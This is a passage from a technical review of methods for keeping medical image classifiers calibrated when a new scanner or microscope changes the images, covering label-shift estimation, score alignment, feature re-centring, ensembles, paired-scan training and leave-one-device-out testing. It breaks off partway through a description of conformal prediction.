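Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, use the frequency ratios to estimate calibration itself. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 labelled source cases and 1,000 unlabelled new ones, and the disease rate has doubled from 20% to 40%. On the source device, 110 cases have a probability of about 82%, and 90 of them have the disease. With twice the disease rate, about 180 diseased cases should fall in the same range on the new device. If the range contains 195 new cases in total, the estimated share with the disease is

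$$\frac{2\times90}{195}\approx0.92$$

The model's probability is therefore about 10 percentage points too low. LaSCal repeats this estimate for each class and probability range, then sets the temperature to minimize the estimated errors.

Four uncorrected networks had an average class-wise calibration error of 19.4 (summed over 20 species and multiplied by 100) on photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras. A temperature fitted on the source data lowered the error to 17.3, and LaSCal lowered it to 14.7. TransCal also reached 14.7, although it assumes covariate shift and the experiment changed the class frequencies. Because these methods adjust only one temperature, they can produce similar corrections from different assumptions, so a good result is weak evidence that a method's assumption was correct.

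LaSCal's most striking result, on CIFAR-100, calls for some caution. LaSCal reduced the error from 70.5 to 5.9, while a temperature fitted on source data reduced it only to 28.5. Popordanoska and colleagues note that LaSCal chose a considerably higher temperature than the other methods, and they suspect the optimisation was responsible. With 100 equally common classes, a high enough temperature gives every class a probability close to 1%, which brings the class-wise error close to zero but makes the probabilities useless.

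They also estimated a tumour classifier's calibration error on images of lymph nodes as the ratio of healthy to cancerous samples changed from 5:1 to 1:4. The estimates stayed close to the true error, but were more uncertain under larger changes. With 1,000 samples the estimates were too high, and the researchers suggest using about 4,000 for accuracy. Only the class mix changed in this test; the images came from the same distribution as the source. In a harder test, they changed the class frequencies and also used images from animal cameras at new locations, with different lighting, angles and backgrounds. LaSCal still did better than a temperature fitted to the source data. The test wasn't designed to study changes in camera hardware, so it gives limited support for using the method on a new device.

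An impossible estimate can reveal that the label-shift assumption is false. On the old scanner, the pneumonia model classifies at most 84% of patients as sick, even if all of them have pneumonia. If a new scanner adds 2 to every reading, the model classifies 92% of patients as sick, and BBSE estimates a disease rate of about 112%. A smaller offset gives a plausible estimate, so this check doesn't detect the false assumption.

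### Aligning the scores

*Unsupervised prediction alignment* (UPA) makes the opposite assumption, that the disease rate has stayed about the same and the equipment has changed the scores. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, developed it for models that still rank cases well on a new device but whose thresholds no longer suit it. The method replaces each new score with the old score at the same percentile:

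$$q=F_{\mathrm{old}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\mathrm{new}}(p)\bigr)$$

$F_{\mathrm{new}}(p)$ is the share of scores on the new device that are at most $p$, and $F_{\mathrm{old}}^{-1}$ gives the score at that percentile on the old device. Suppose a hospital collects these percentiles:

| Percentile | Score on new scanner | Score on old scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 90th | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 95th | 0.90 | 0.80 |

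A score of 0.82 from the new scanner becomes 0.70. A score of 0.86 lies halfway between 0.82 and 0.90, so it becomes 0.75, halfway between 0.70 and 0.80. If the hospital recalls patients who score above 0.70, it would recall 10% of patients with the old scanner and about 21% with the new one. Alignment brings the new scanner's recall rate back to 10%. It also keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

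For the pneumonia model, UPA exactly corrects both an offset and a change of scale. If the new scanner adds noise, the aligned scores also have the same distribution as the old ones, so mean confidence returns to 0.84. But accuracy remains 0.76, so the model is still overconfident by 0.08 on average.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a mammography model and set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner so that *sensitivity*, the share of cancers it flags, equalled *specificity*, the share of healthy images it clears. They then tested it on three other makes of scanner. They also trained a model to recognise tumour tissue on slides from three hospitals and tested it at two more, where the staining differed. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

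| Test images | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Mammograms, Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| Mammograms, GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Tissue, fourth hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Tissue, fifth hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

Youden's index improved greatly on the Giotto scanner but hardly changed elsewhere. In all five tests, however, alignment largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. A clinic that chose its threshold to keep recalls manageable would benefit from the restored balance even if Youden's index stayed the same.

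The paper also reports the ECE, which was 0.13 on the reference scanner, 0.29 on an unseen scanner before alignment and 0.14 afterwards. Alignment can make a new scanner's scores resemble the old ones but cannot correct errors already in the old scores. Part of the 0.13 probably arises because 22.7% of the training images showed cancer, compared with 2.5% of the reference set. A hospital should therefore recalibrate the model on the source device before aligning the new scores.

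The method needs little data. With scores from 250 new mammography examinations, it restored the balance well, and results were stable with 500 new examinations and 1,000 reference ones. The researchers also simulated a gradual change of scanner and a software update that sharpened the images. They refitted the alignment for each scanner separately every week, using examinations from the previous two weeks. The balance recovered quickly after the update.

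A method that keeps the scores at a fixed distribution will also hide real changes in how common a disease is. Suppose the scanner stays the same and an outbreak raises the pneumonia rate from 50% to 85%. Without alignment, the model classifies 74% of patients as sick and finds 84% of the pneumonia cases. With alignment, it classifies 50% of patients as sick, as it did before the outbreak, and finds 58% of the cases. The average predicted probability also returns to 50%, far below the true rate. If the disease became rarer, alignment would produce more false alarms.

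In the mammography data, the share of images showing cancer ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, so the assumption of equal rates was reasonable. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest monitoring patient characteristics and waiting a few days before correcting the scores, so that staff can look for other causes. If the new rate is known, the hospital can resample the reference cases to match it.

Scanning the same patients on both devices would allow a safer version, because only the device would differ within each pair of scans. The hospital could fit the alignment once and keep it fixed, so a later outbreak would still raise the scores. It would have to collect new pairs after a software update.

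### Re-centring the features

The blood-cell study found that a new collection mainly shifts the mean of each feature in the embedding. A hospital can remove such a shift before the embedding reaches the classifier. It measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of each feature over a batch of new images and replaces the feature value $h$ with

$$h'=\frac{h-\mu}{s}$$

Standardising the features in each batch removes both an offset and a change of scale introduced by the new device, if each batch has the same mix of classes as the source data. The classifier must have been trained on source features standardised in the same way.

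If the mix of cells changes, the mean of their features changes even on the same device. The mean of a batch that is mostly neutrophils is close to that of neutrophils alone, so subtracting it moves typical neutrophils towards the middle of the feature space, which the classifier associates with an even mixture of cells. In Sharma and Tapadiva's experiment, ordinary re-centring raised the average macro-F1 by 0.032 over the 18 scenarios but lowered it in six of them. It lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 with a mix similar to circulating blood and by 0.08 with mostly neutrophils.

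They therefore tested *class-balanced re-standardisation* (CBR). The source classifier first guesses the type of each new cell. CBR then computes the mean embedding for each guessed type and averages these means with equal weight:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\operatorname{mean}\{h_i:\hat c_i=c\}$$

$C$ is the set of types that appear among the guesses $\hat c_i$. A thousand neutrophils and ten basophils now count equally. The method also divides by the standard deviation within the guessed types, but this adds little benefit.

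The pneumonia model illustrates the advantages and disadvantages of CBR. On the old scanner, with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, both methods correctly subtract nothing. The table shows how much they subtract after three changes when the existing model supplies the guesses.

| Change | Correct amount | Ordinary re-centring | Class-balanced re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner adds 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
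| Disease rate rises to 85% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Both | 1 | 1.70 | 0.62 |

CBR is much less sensitive to the disease rate, but it corrects less than half of a pure offset. After the scanner adds 1, the model labels half of the healthy patients as sick. These errors lower both group means, so their average understates the offset. With correct labels, CBR would subtract exactly 1.

The blood-cell results fit this pattern. CBR raised the average macro-F1 in all 18 scenarios, by between 0.007 and 0.109, with a mean of 0.059. This was about 61% of the gain possible with the true labels. However, macro-F1 fell in 29 of the 270 combinations of network and scenario, mostly those with the most unequal cell mixes. With only 16 cells in a batch and a mix similar to blood, CBR lowered macro-F1 in 46% of random draws, although the average still rose slightly. Sharma and Tapadiva recommend batches of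 at least 32 cells.

Its effect on calibration was more modest. CBR alone reduced the average ECE from 0.348 to 0.290, and adding a temperature fitted on the source reduced it to 0.254. The combination lowered the ECE in 43 of 45 pairings of network and collection, so it helps fairly reliably. But a temperature fitted on four labelled cells from the new collection gave an average ECE of 0.165. A laboratory that can label even a few cells will probably improve its confidence scores more that way, and can still use CBR to improve accuracy.

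### Minimising entropy

*Test-time adaptation* changes the model while it processes new images. Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2021, recomputes the statistics of the network's normalisation layers on each batch and adjusts those layers to lower the entropy of the predictions. A prediction's entropy is zero if one class has a probability of 100% and highest if all classes have the same probability. The method is based on the assumption that low-entropy predictions tend to be correct, so lowering the entropy should also make the model more accurate on the new images.

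The calculation contains no information about whether a prediction is right. With two classes and log-odds $\ell$, the entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\ell}=-\ell\,\sigma(\ell)\bigl(1-\sigma(\ell)\bigr)$$

This has the opposite sign to $\ell$, so lowering the entropy of a prediction always moves its log-odds further from zero and raises the confidence, even if the answer is wrong. If the procedure could change only the temperature, it would push the temperature towards zero and every confidence towards 100%. An overconfident model needs a higher temperature, so the procedure would make it more overconfident.

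Adaptation can still improve calibration if accuracy rises more than confidence. At the second hospital in the opening example, confidence was 95% and accuracy 80%. If adaptation raises confidence to 99% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the gap between them grows from 15 to 19 percentage points. If accuracy also rises, to 90%, the gap shrinks to 9 points. Without labels, the hospital cannot tell which happened, because it sees the same increase in confidence either way.

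Minimising entropy alone can also drive all predictions into a single class. SHOT, a related method, discourages this with a second term that rewards predicting a wide spread of classes across the batch. That term is harmful when the true classes are unequal in frequency. In the blood-cell experiment, a version of SHOT lowered macro-F1 in 10 of the 18 scenarios, by as much as 0.265. Sharma and Tapadiva did not report its ECE, so the experiment does not show how much it changed confidence.

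All batch-based adaptation also makes a patient's result depend on the other patients in the batch. The same X-ray could get a different probability in a batch from the emergency department than in a batch of routine examinations. The hospital should check calibration again after using any method that changes the features or weights, as it would after retraining.

### Assumptions and warning signs

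Hospital records can help staff choose between these assumptions. If referrals and patient ages stayed the same while the scanner software changed, that favours aligning the scores over correcting for a new disease rate. If both the patients and the equipment changed, none of the methods below is well justified without labels or paired scans.

| Method | Assumption | Data needed | Sign of failure |
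|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Label probabilities stay the same for each input, and inputs from the devices overlap | Labelled source cases and unlabelled new ones | A few source cases carry most of the weight |
| Expectation consistency loss | Label probabilities stay the same for each input | Labelled source images, unlabelled new ones and the ability to retrain | The loss may give no sign, but the same specimen gets different probabilities on the two devices |
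| BBSE and LaSCal | Only the class frequencies have changed | Labelled source cases and model outputs on new ones, about 4,000 for LaSCal | A class frequency below zero or above 100%, or one that contradicts clinic records |
| Prediction alignment | The disease rate is stable and the model still ranks cases well | About 1,000 reference examinations and 250 to 500 new ones | Patient records show a change in age, referrals or disease |
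| Ordinary re-centring | The device shifts or rescales each feature, and the class mix is stable | A batch of new embeddings | The effect varies with the mix of patients in the batch |
| Class-balanced re-standardisation | The device mainly shifts the feature means, and most guessed classes are right | At least 32 new embeddings | Some classes have few or no guessed cases |
| Entropy minimisation | Clear-cut predictions are usually correct | Batches of new images and access to the network's weights | Confidence keeps rising, or one class takes over the predictions |

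## Preparing a model for devices it has not met

A manufacturer often finishes a model before it knows which scanners its customers will use. It has no images from those scanners, not even the unlabelled batch that prediction alignment or re-centring needs. It can still choose training, calibration and testing methods so that the model's confidence is less likely to become miscalibrated on unfamiliar equipment.

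In 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these choices, training 420 models for eight tasks. Four tasks were medical (breast density, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and lymph-node tissue), and four used everyday photographs, drawings or pictures from animal cameras. They started 240 models from random weights and 180 from foundation models such as DINOv2 and CLIP, which were already pretrained on huge image collections. They combined five training losses with ten recalibration methods, used no images from the new scanners, hospitals or locations for fitting, and measured ECE and Brier score on both source and new data.

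### Pretraining and the training loss

The models that started from foundation models were better calibrated on both source and new data, whichever correction the researchers applied. Size does not explain the advantage, because a network of the same size was better calibrated when it started from DINOv2's weights than when it started from random ones. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones.

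Even pretrained networks can be poorly calibrated, however. The 15 in the blood-cell study had an average ECE of 0.35 on new collections. That study kept the encoders frozen and trained only a linear classifier, while Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned the networks for each task.

Two of the training losses discourage extreme confidence. *Label smoothing* replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a slightly lower one. With four classes and the strength that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the targets are 96.25% for the true class and 1.25% for each of the others. *Entropy regularisation* adds a penalty to the loss when the predicted probabilities are concentrated on one class. Without any later correction, using both together gave the lowest ECE on new data in seven of the eight tasks. The combination halved the ECE of ordinary training in two photograph tasks and was more consistent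 than either method alone.

After recalibration, no training loss consistently beat the ordinary one, so a developer who can fit a temperature has little reason to change the loss. The combined loss is more useful for a product that reports its raw probabilities.

### Adding unrelated images

For single models, the most effective correction was to add a few images that had nothing to do with the task. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures for every task, including mammography. A texture has no correct breast density, so they gave each of the $K$ classes a target probability of $1/K$. With $n$ labelled source images and $m$ textures, the temperature minimises

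$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\hat q_{i,y_i}\;-\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat q_{jk}$$

The second sum is lowest when the model is completely unsure about the textures. If it is confident about them, the fit has to raise the temperature for every image.

Suppose the pneumonia network reports 95% confidence on 1,000 source images and is right on 950 of them. It also reports 95% on 100 textures, where the target confidence is 50%. The best single confidence for all 1,100 images is (950 + 50)/1,100, or 91%, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.28. This reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy from 15 to 11 percentage points at the second hospital, where accuracy is 80%, but increases it from 0 to 4 points at the first.

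The experiments showed the same trade-off. Adding textures improved calibration on new data in all eight tasks but worsened it on the source data in several, including the chest X-rays and retinal photographs. A set of textures about a tenth the size of the source calibration set usually gave a good compromise. The textures were much further from the source images in embedding space in some tasks than in others, but they helped in both cases.

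A temperature chosen this way contains no information about the next scanner. It only lowers the model's confidence, which helps because networks are usually overconfident on new data. If a sharper scanner made the model underconfident, this temperature would make it more so.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested energy-based calibration, which gives each image its own temperature, computed from the overall size of its logits. Its developers had reported the best results to date on artificially damaged photographs, but their method used unrelated images and the competing methods did not. In their 2025 comparison, Roschewitz and colleagues gave every method the same unrelated images of textures. They found no significant difference between the methods, and plain temperature scaling gave the most consistent results.

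### Ensembles

An *ensemble* averages the probabilities predicted by several models, so its confidence falls when they disagree. If two models give an image a 95% probability of pneumonia and a third gives it 5%, the average is 65%. Models often disagree more on unfamiliar images, so an ensemble can become less confident on a new device without any data from that device.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated on new data than their individual members, whichever correction they used. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave lower errors on new data than fitting one to the finished ensemble, though the latter gave lower errors on the source data in most tasks.

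A likely reason is that an ensemble of calibrated members is slightly underconfident on the source. Suppose its confidence there is 90% but its accuracy is 95%. Fitting a temperature to the ensemble would give 0.75, which sharpens every probability. On an image from the new device where the models disagree, this would raise the confidence from 65% to 70%, removing some of the underconfidence that is useful there.

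The textures that helped single models often made ensembles worse, on both new and source data. Roschewitz and colleagues do not establish why, but averaging and textures both lower confidence, so together they may lower it too far. The most robust combination in their study was an ensemble of fine-tuned foundation models, each with an ordinary temperature fitted before averaging.

### When only the scanner changes

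Four of the eight tasks mix several kinds of shift, and three others involve only a change of population or staining. The researchers list the scanner as the only change for just one task, mammography, in which the model assigns each image to one of four density classes. The researchers used 169,758 images from the Selenia Dimensions for training and 43,055 for validation. The table gives the test sets, with a rough estimate of the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance, assuming ten equal groups of images with confidences near 70%.

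| Test images | Number | ECE from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Selenia Dimensions (source) | 52,975 | 0.005 |
| Selenia Dimensions, C-view | 108,369 | 0.004 |
| Senograph 2000D | 13,268 | 0.010 |
| Senographe Essential | 12,218 | 0.010 |
| Lorad Selenia | 10,515 | 0.011 |
| Clearview CSm | 8,128 | 0.013 |
| Senographe Pristina | 498 | 0.052 |

The true chance values are somewhat higher because several images come from the same woman. For the Pristina, chance could hide a moderate calibration error or make one appear. An average that weights every scanner equally is therefore less precise than one would expect from a total of about 153,000 new-scanner images.

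Roschewitz and colleagues plot the calibration errors without printing their values, so the mammography results are more useful for choosing a method than for predicting the ECE. Textures improved single models on the other scanners but worsened ensembles. Calibrating the ensemble's members before averaging worked better there than calibrating the ensemble afterwards. The scans are not paired, so differences between the women may explain part of the results.

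### Temperatures for unseen shifts

Some researchers have tried to prepare the calibration method for the model's failures by damaging the source images. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) added random noise to the labelled validation images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps from its normal level to the level of random guessing. They then fitted an ordinary confidence correction to the damaged images.

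They tested the result on changes that were not used in the fitting, such as rotation, blur and fog. The table averages their results for temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

| Networks | Temperature, clean images | Temperature, noisy images | Isotonic, clean images | Isotonic, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.159 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.077 |
| Seven trained on ImageNet | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.139 | 0.049 |

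VGG19 on ImageNet was an exception to these averages. Fitting the temperature on noisy images raised its ECE from 0.045 to 0.093. On the source, the ECE after temperature scaling returned to about the level of the uncorrected network. A single temperature has to be a compromise between undamaged and ruined images. If a two-class network always reported 95% confidence while its accuracy fell evenly from 95% to 50% as the images got worse, the fitted confidence would be about 73%, far too low for clean images. Isotonic regression can lower some confidences more than others, and it stayed well calibrated on the source.

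The method also improved calibration on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, but Tomani and colleagues did not test a change of camera. Roschewitz and colleagues left the method out of their experiments. They argue that it can work only to the extent that the random changes resemble the shift that later occurs. Noise resembles the effect of a lower exposure quite well, but not that of a different colour filter.

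*Density-aware calibration*, which Christian Tomani and other researchers proposed in 2023, raises the temperature for images whose embeddings lie far from known data. In a simplified form,

$$T(x)=a+b\,d(x)$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from the image's embedding to its nearest neighbours among the source images. The full method uses distances at several layers of the network. A developer fits $a$ and $b$ on source images, where most distances are small, so the temperature for a distant image is an extrapolation. Distance is also an imperfect guide to harm, as the studies of mitosis detection and blood cells found.

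In earlier tests on artificially damaged photographs, density-aware calibration combined with energy-based calibration gave the best results. In the 2025 comparison, adding density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammography but made some corrections worse on lymph-node tissue, where staining differed between hospitals. It hardly affected results on chest X-rays and two of the photograph tasks. The mammography gain is encouraging because only the scanner changes in that task, but it comes from a single dataset.

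A developer who already has labelled data from several devices can use the differences between them. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* first fits a separate temperature $\hat T_k$ for each source of data $k$. It then looks for weights $\theta$ that predict this temperature from an image's embedding $h$:

$$\min_\theta\sum_k\sum_i\bigl(\theta\cdot h_{ik}-\hat T_k\bigr)^2$$

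The software gives a new image the temperature $\theta\cdot h$ without needing to identify the device that recorded it. Suppose images from two scanners need temperatures of 0.63 and 1.64. An image from a third scanner, with an embedding halfway between theirs, gets a temperature of about 1.14. That temperature is right only if the third scanner's effect on confidence is also halfway between those of the other two.

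Yu and colleagues fitted the method on microscope images of cells from four laboratory experiments and tested it on images from 14 others. With a ResNet-50 network, the average ECE on the unseen experiments was 0.262 without correction, 0.138 with one shared temperature and 0.053 with the predicted temperatures. The gains were much smaller on photographs of landmarks, where the ECE fell from 0.108 with a shared temperature to 0.098 with predicted ones.

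Roschewitz and colleagues did not test this method either, because they consider it impractical to expect labelled data from several sources that also represent the later shift. That objection is weaker for a large vendor with images from a dozen scanners than for a hospital with one. But even the vendor's regression would be fitted to only a dozen temperatures, one per scanner, however many images each scanner provides.

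### Training on paired scans

With paired scans, a developer can train the network itself to be insensitive to the device. Most of this work comes from pathology, because a laboratory can scan the same slide repeatedly.

Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, released paired images of 480 tissue regions from 48 slides, each recorded on five scanners. They used the pairs only for testing. For training, they made an altered copy of each image with different colours or contrast, and penalised the model when its output changed:

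$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{task}}\bigl(F(x),y\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{consistency}}\bigl(F(x),F(x_{\mathrm{altered}})\bigr)$$

The model $F$ marks each pixel as cancer, the supporting tissue around it, or background. Its training images came from two of the five scanners. The researchers used the Dice score to measure how well two markings agree, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. The last column compares the model's markings with those of human annotators on a separate test set.

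| Training | Mean agreement between scanners | Worst pair of scanners | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered colours | 0.849 | 0.756 | 0.800 |
| Random colour changes | 0.868 | 0.787 | 0.805 |
| The same, with consistency loss | 0.896 | 0.839 | 0.813 |
| Random stain changes | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.806 |
| The same, with consistency loss | 0.902 | 0.849 | 0.818 |
| Colours and contrast from other images | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.803 |
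| The same, with consistency loss | 0.903 | 0.854 | 0.821 |

The consistency loss improved every column, most of all for the worst pair of scanners. But Ryu and colleagues measured agreement between scanners, not calibration, and a model can give the same wrong answer on every scanner. For example, a model that gives the same answer for every image has perfect agreement. Raising $\lambda$ above 0.3 kept improving agreement but made the markings less accurate.

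Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, used paired scans in the training itself. Their model predicts from a lung cancer slide whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. They kept the encoder frozen and inserted a small network that maps its embeddings to new ones. With $d$ as the cosine distance between two new embeddings, their *ScanGen* loss is

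$$(1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{same specimen}}^{\,2}+\alpha\,\max\bigl(0,\;r-d_{\text{same scanner}}\bigr)^2$$

The first term pulls together the embeddings of two scans of one specimen from different scanners. The second separates the embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner until they are at least $r$ apart. Without the second term, the network could satisfy the first by giving every slide the same embedding.

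The researchers trained the model with this loss on 54 specimens and tested it on 224 others, using the same six scanners. The average AUC over five encoders rose from 0.754 to 0.775. They measured disagreement between scanners by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a specimen's logits across scanners divided by the absolute value of their mean. Its average fell from 0.40 to 0.25.

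This measure cannot reveal overconfidence. If every logit were ten times larger, the standard deviation and the mean would both grow tenfold and the coefficient would stay the same, while nearly every probability would move close to 0 or 1. The coefficient can also fall when the scanners disagree as much as before. Logits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from three scanners have a coefficient of 0.41, but adding 2 to each lowers it to 0.14. Carloni and colleagues did not measure calibration, so it may have improved or worsened.

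The result depended on which scanners were used for training as well as how many. Training with three of the six reduced the coefficient by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five. The best combinations always included a Hamamatsu scanner and the Leica GT450, while the worst most often included both Leica models. A laboratory preparing paired scans therefore has reason to choose scanners from different makers.

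Two projects from 2026 changed the encoder so that any later task could benefit. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, which trains small additions to the encoder that amount to less than 5% of its weights. Each training step uses 900 positions on a set of tissue samples, imaged under two combinations of scanner and stain. For each position under the first combination, the encoder must find the same position among all 900 under the second. All the candidates come from one scanner, so recognising the scanner does not help.

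The researchers left 2 of 7 scanners and 3 of 13 stains out of the training. On combinations of scanner and stain that included at least one of those left out, all seven encoders found the matching tissue under another scanner more than 99% of the time, compared with 75% to 98% before the training. But the test used the same tissue positions as the training, so part of the gain may come from having trained on that tissue.

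SPECTRA's developers measured calibration on 16 standard pathology datasets, and the average ECE rose for four of the seven encoders. Most of the deterioration came from two small breast datasets. On one of them, with 132 test images, the ECE of UNI2-h rose from 0.084 to 0.234 while its macro-F1 improved. With so few images, chance may explain part of the increase. If the other dataset, which has 570 test images, is excluded, the average ECE rises for only two encoders.

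Filiot and colleagues used the same datasets, and their fine-tuning improved calibration for five encoders and worsened it for five. It lowered UNI2-h's ECE from 0.037 to 0.025, while SPECTRA made the same encoder's calibration worse. The outcome evidently depends on the fine-tuning recipe, and SPECTRA's developers point out that Filiot and colleagues had not published theirs as of September 2026.

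Neither project measured ECE on one scanner after calibrating on another, so their ECE results are only indirect evidence of how well calibrated a model would be on a new device. Stable embeddings do not guarantee stable probabilities either, since H0-mini's probabilities shifted between scanners even though its embeddings were stable.

### Changing the images instead

Developers can also try to remove the device's effect from the image before the model sees it. The simplest colour normalisation gives every image the same mean and spread as a reference image in each colour channel:

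$$x'=\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the image itself, so the method needs no other data from the new device. But it removes differences in brightness caused by the tissue as well as those caused by the scanner. Suppose healthy tissue has a mean brightness of 0.7 and a tumour 0.5, because its crowded cell nuclei take up more dye. Normalising both to 0.7 brightens the tumour by 0.2 even if the scanner has not changed, and a model that relied partly on darkness loses that information.

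When Ryu and colleagues plotted the colour statistics of the SCORPION images, the distributions for the five scanners largely overlapped. Most of the scanners separated clearly only when the researchers compared each scan with a scan of the same region on a reference device. Differences between tissues had hidden the differences between scanners, so a method that looks at one image at a time is likely to respond mostly to the tissue.

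Stain normalisation is more selective. It estimates how much of each dye every pixel contains and redraws the image with standard dye colours. SPECTRA's developers say such methods help against some staining differences but do not explicitly address a scanner's optics, resolution, compression or software. They also warn that the methods may suppress colour that matters for the diagnosis. Carloni and colleagues add that normalisation is hard to apply when a laboratory has kept only the embeddings of its images.

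*ComBat*, a statistical method from genetics that is now common in brain imaging, harmonises measurements instead of pixels. For feature $g$ of patient $j$ on scanner $i$, it assumes

$$y_{ijg}=\alpha_g+\beta_g\cdot x_{ij}+\gamma_{ig}+\delta_{ig}\,\varepsilon_{ijg}$$

where $x_{ij}$ contains known characteristics such as age, $\gamma_{ig}$ is the scanner's offset, $\delta_{ig}$ its scale and $\varepsilon_{ijg}$ random variation. ComBat estimates the offset and scale for each scanner, using all the features together to steady the estimates, and removes them. It therefore needs a batch of measurements from the new scanner and cannot prepare a model in advance.

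ComBat also attributes to the scanner any difference between patients that $x_{ij}$ does not include. In the one-feature pneumonia model, it would fail in the same way as ordinary re-centring. If 85% of a hospital's patients were sick, it would subtract 0.7 from every reading even if the scanner had not changed. A patient with a reading of 1 would then get a probability of 65% instead of the correct 98%. Including the diagnosis in $x_{ij}$ would prevent the error, but new patients do not have a diagnosis yet.

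*Image translation* uses a neural network to redraw images from one scanner in the style of another. A common design trains the translator against a second network that learns to distinguish translated images from real ones. If 70% of the reference images contain a tumour and only 30% of the new ones do, the translated images can become indistinguishable from the reference images only if the translator makes some healthy tissue look cancerous. The model could then be confident about a tumour that the translation added. Like ComBat, this approach needs images from the new device.

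A developer who has no images from other devices can vary the training images instead, simulating noise, blur, compression and different colour filters so that the network learns not to depend on those features. This is called *augmentation*, and the colour and stain changes in the SCORPION experiment are examples. It goes wrong when a simulated change erases the sign of disease. If strong blur removes the tiny calcium deposits from a mammogram that is still labelled "cancer", the network learns to predict cancer from images that show no evidence of it. Augmentation also prepares a network only for the changes its developer thought of. DinoBloom, the blood-cell encoder, was insensitive to artificial colour changes but failed on real images from another microscope.

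Researchers usually judge all these methods by accuracy or agreement between scanners, so their effect on confidence is uncertain. The most direct evidence in their favour comes from the colour calibration slide that improved the confidence estimates of a prostate cancer model at four laboratories. Scanning a slide with known colours measures the scanner's effect on colour separately from the tissue, so a tumour cannot distort the correction.

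### Leaving out one device at a time

A developer with data from several devices can simulate a new one by holding one out. With five scanners, they train and calibrate the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each scanner has been held out once. They must not use the held-out scanner's data to choose the temperature, the augmentation or the stopping point. Afterwards they can train the final model on all five.

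A random split gives a more flattering result because every scanner appears in both the training and test images. Embeddings reveal the device, so a network can learn a separate correction for each scanner. In the one-feature model, a network that recognises all five scanners and subtracts the right offset for each would have an accuracy of 0.84 and an ECE of zero on a random split. On images from a sixth scanner that it mistakes for one whose readings are 1 lower, its accuracy would fall to 0.74 and its ECE would rise to 0.12. More images from the first five scanners would not reveal this problem.

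*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* shows how large the difference can be, although it measures embeddings, not confidence. The study used the SCORPION images to test methods that move embeddings from four scanners towards those of a fifth, the reference. It fitted each method both with and without the scanner being tested. The table gives the share of the original distance that three methods removed for one encoder.

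| Method | Scanner included | Scanner left out |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the scanner's mean shift | 39% | 15% |
| Linear map fitted to paired scans | 48% | 29% |
| Estimate the shift from the same slide | 39% | 26% |

For a scanner left out of the fitting, the first method had to use the average shift of the others. Every method lost some of its benefit, but by different amounts. The linear map still reduced the distance most on average, but it noticeably increased the distance for about 20% of the tissue regions, compared with 3% for the method that used the same slide. If the fitting had included every scanner, the test would have made the linear map look safer than it was.

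Leaving out one of two similar scanners, like the two Hamamatsu units in the breast tumour study, barely tests how a model will handle new equipment, so it is better to leave out all of one maker's machines together. All scans of a specimen must stay on the same side of the split, or the model will be tested on tissue it has already seen. A pretrained encoder may also have learned from images made by the excluded scanner, which would weaken the test, and the public records are often too incomplete to check.

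The developer should report the ECE for each excluded device, but a new device could have a higher ECE than any of them. If the next scanner comes from the same range of products as the five tested, the chance that its ECE exceeds all of theirs is roughly one in six. To reduce that chance to one in twenty, the developer would need to test 19 devices.

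## Guarantees on a new device: prediction sets and certified bounds

A hospital may want proof that a model's errors on its new scanner will stay below some limit. *Conformal prediction* can guarantee that a *prediction set*, which is a set of possible labels, contains the true label with a chosen probability, called its *coverage*. A *certified bound* limits how bad a measure such as the Brier score can become under any shift of a given kind and size. Both guarantees depend on assumptions that a change of equipment can break.

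### Building a prediction set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier and needs labelled cases that played no part in its training. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, set out the general procedure. With 99 labelled cases and a coverage target of 90%, it has five steps:

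1. Run the model on each labelled case and compute a *nonconformity score*. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the true label.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at rank $\lceil 0.90\times(99+1)\rceil=90$ as the threshold.
4. For a new image, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one.
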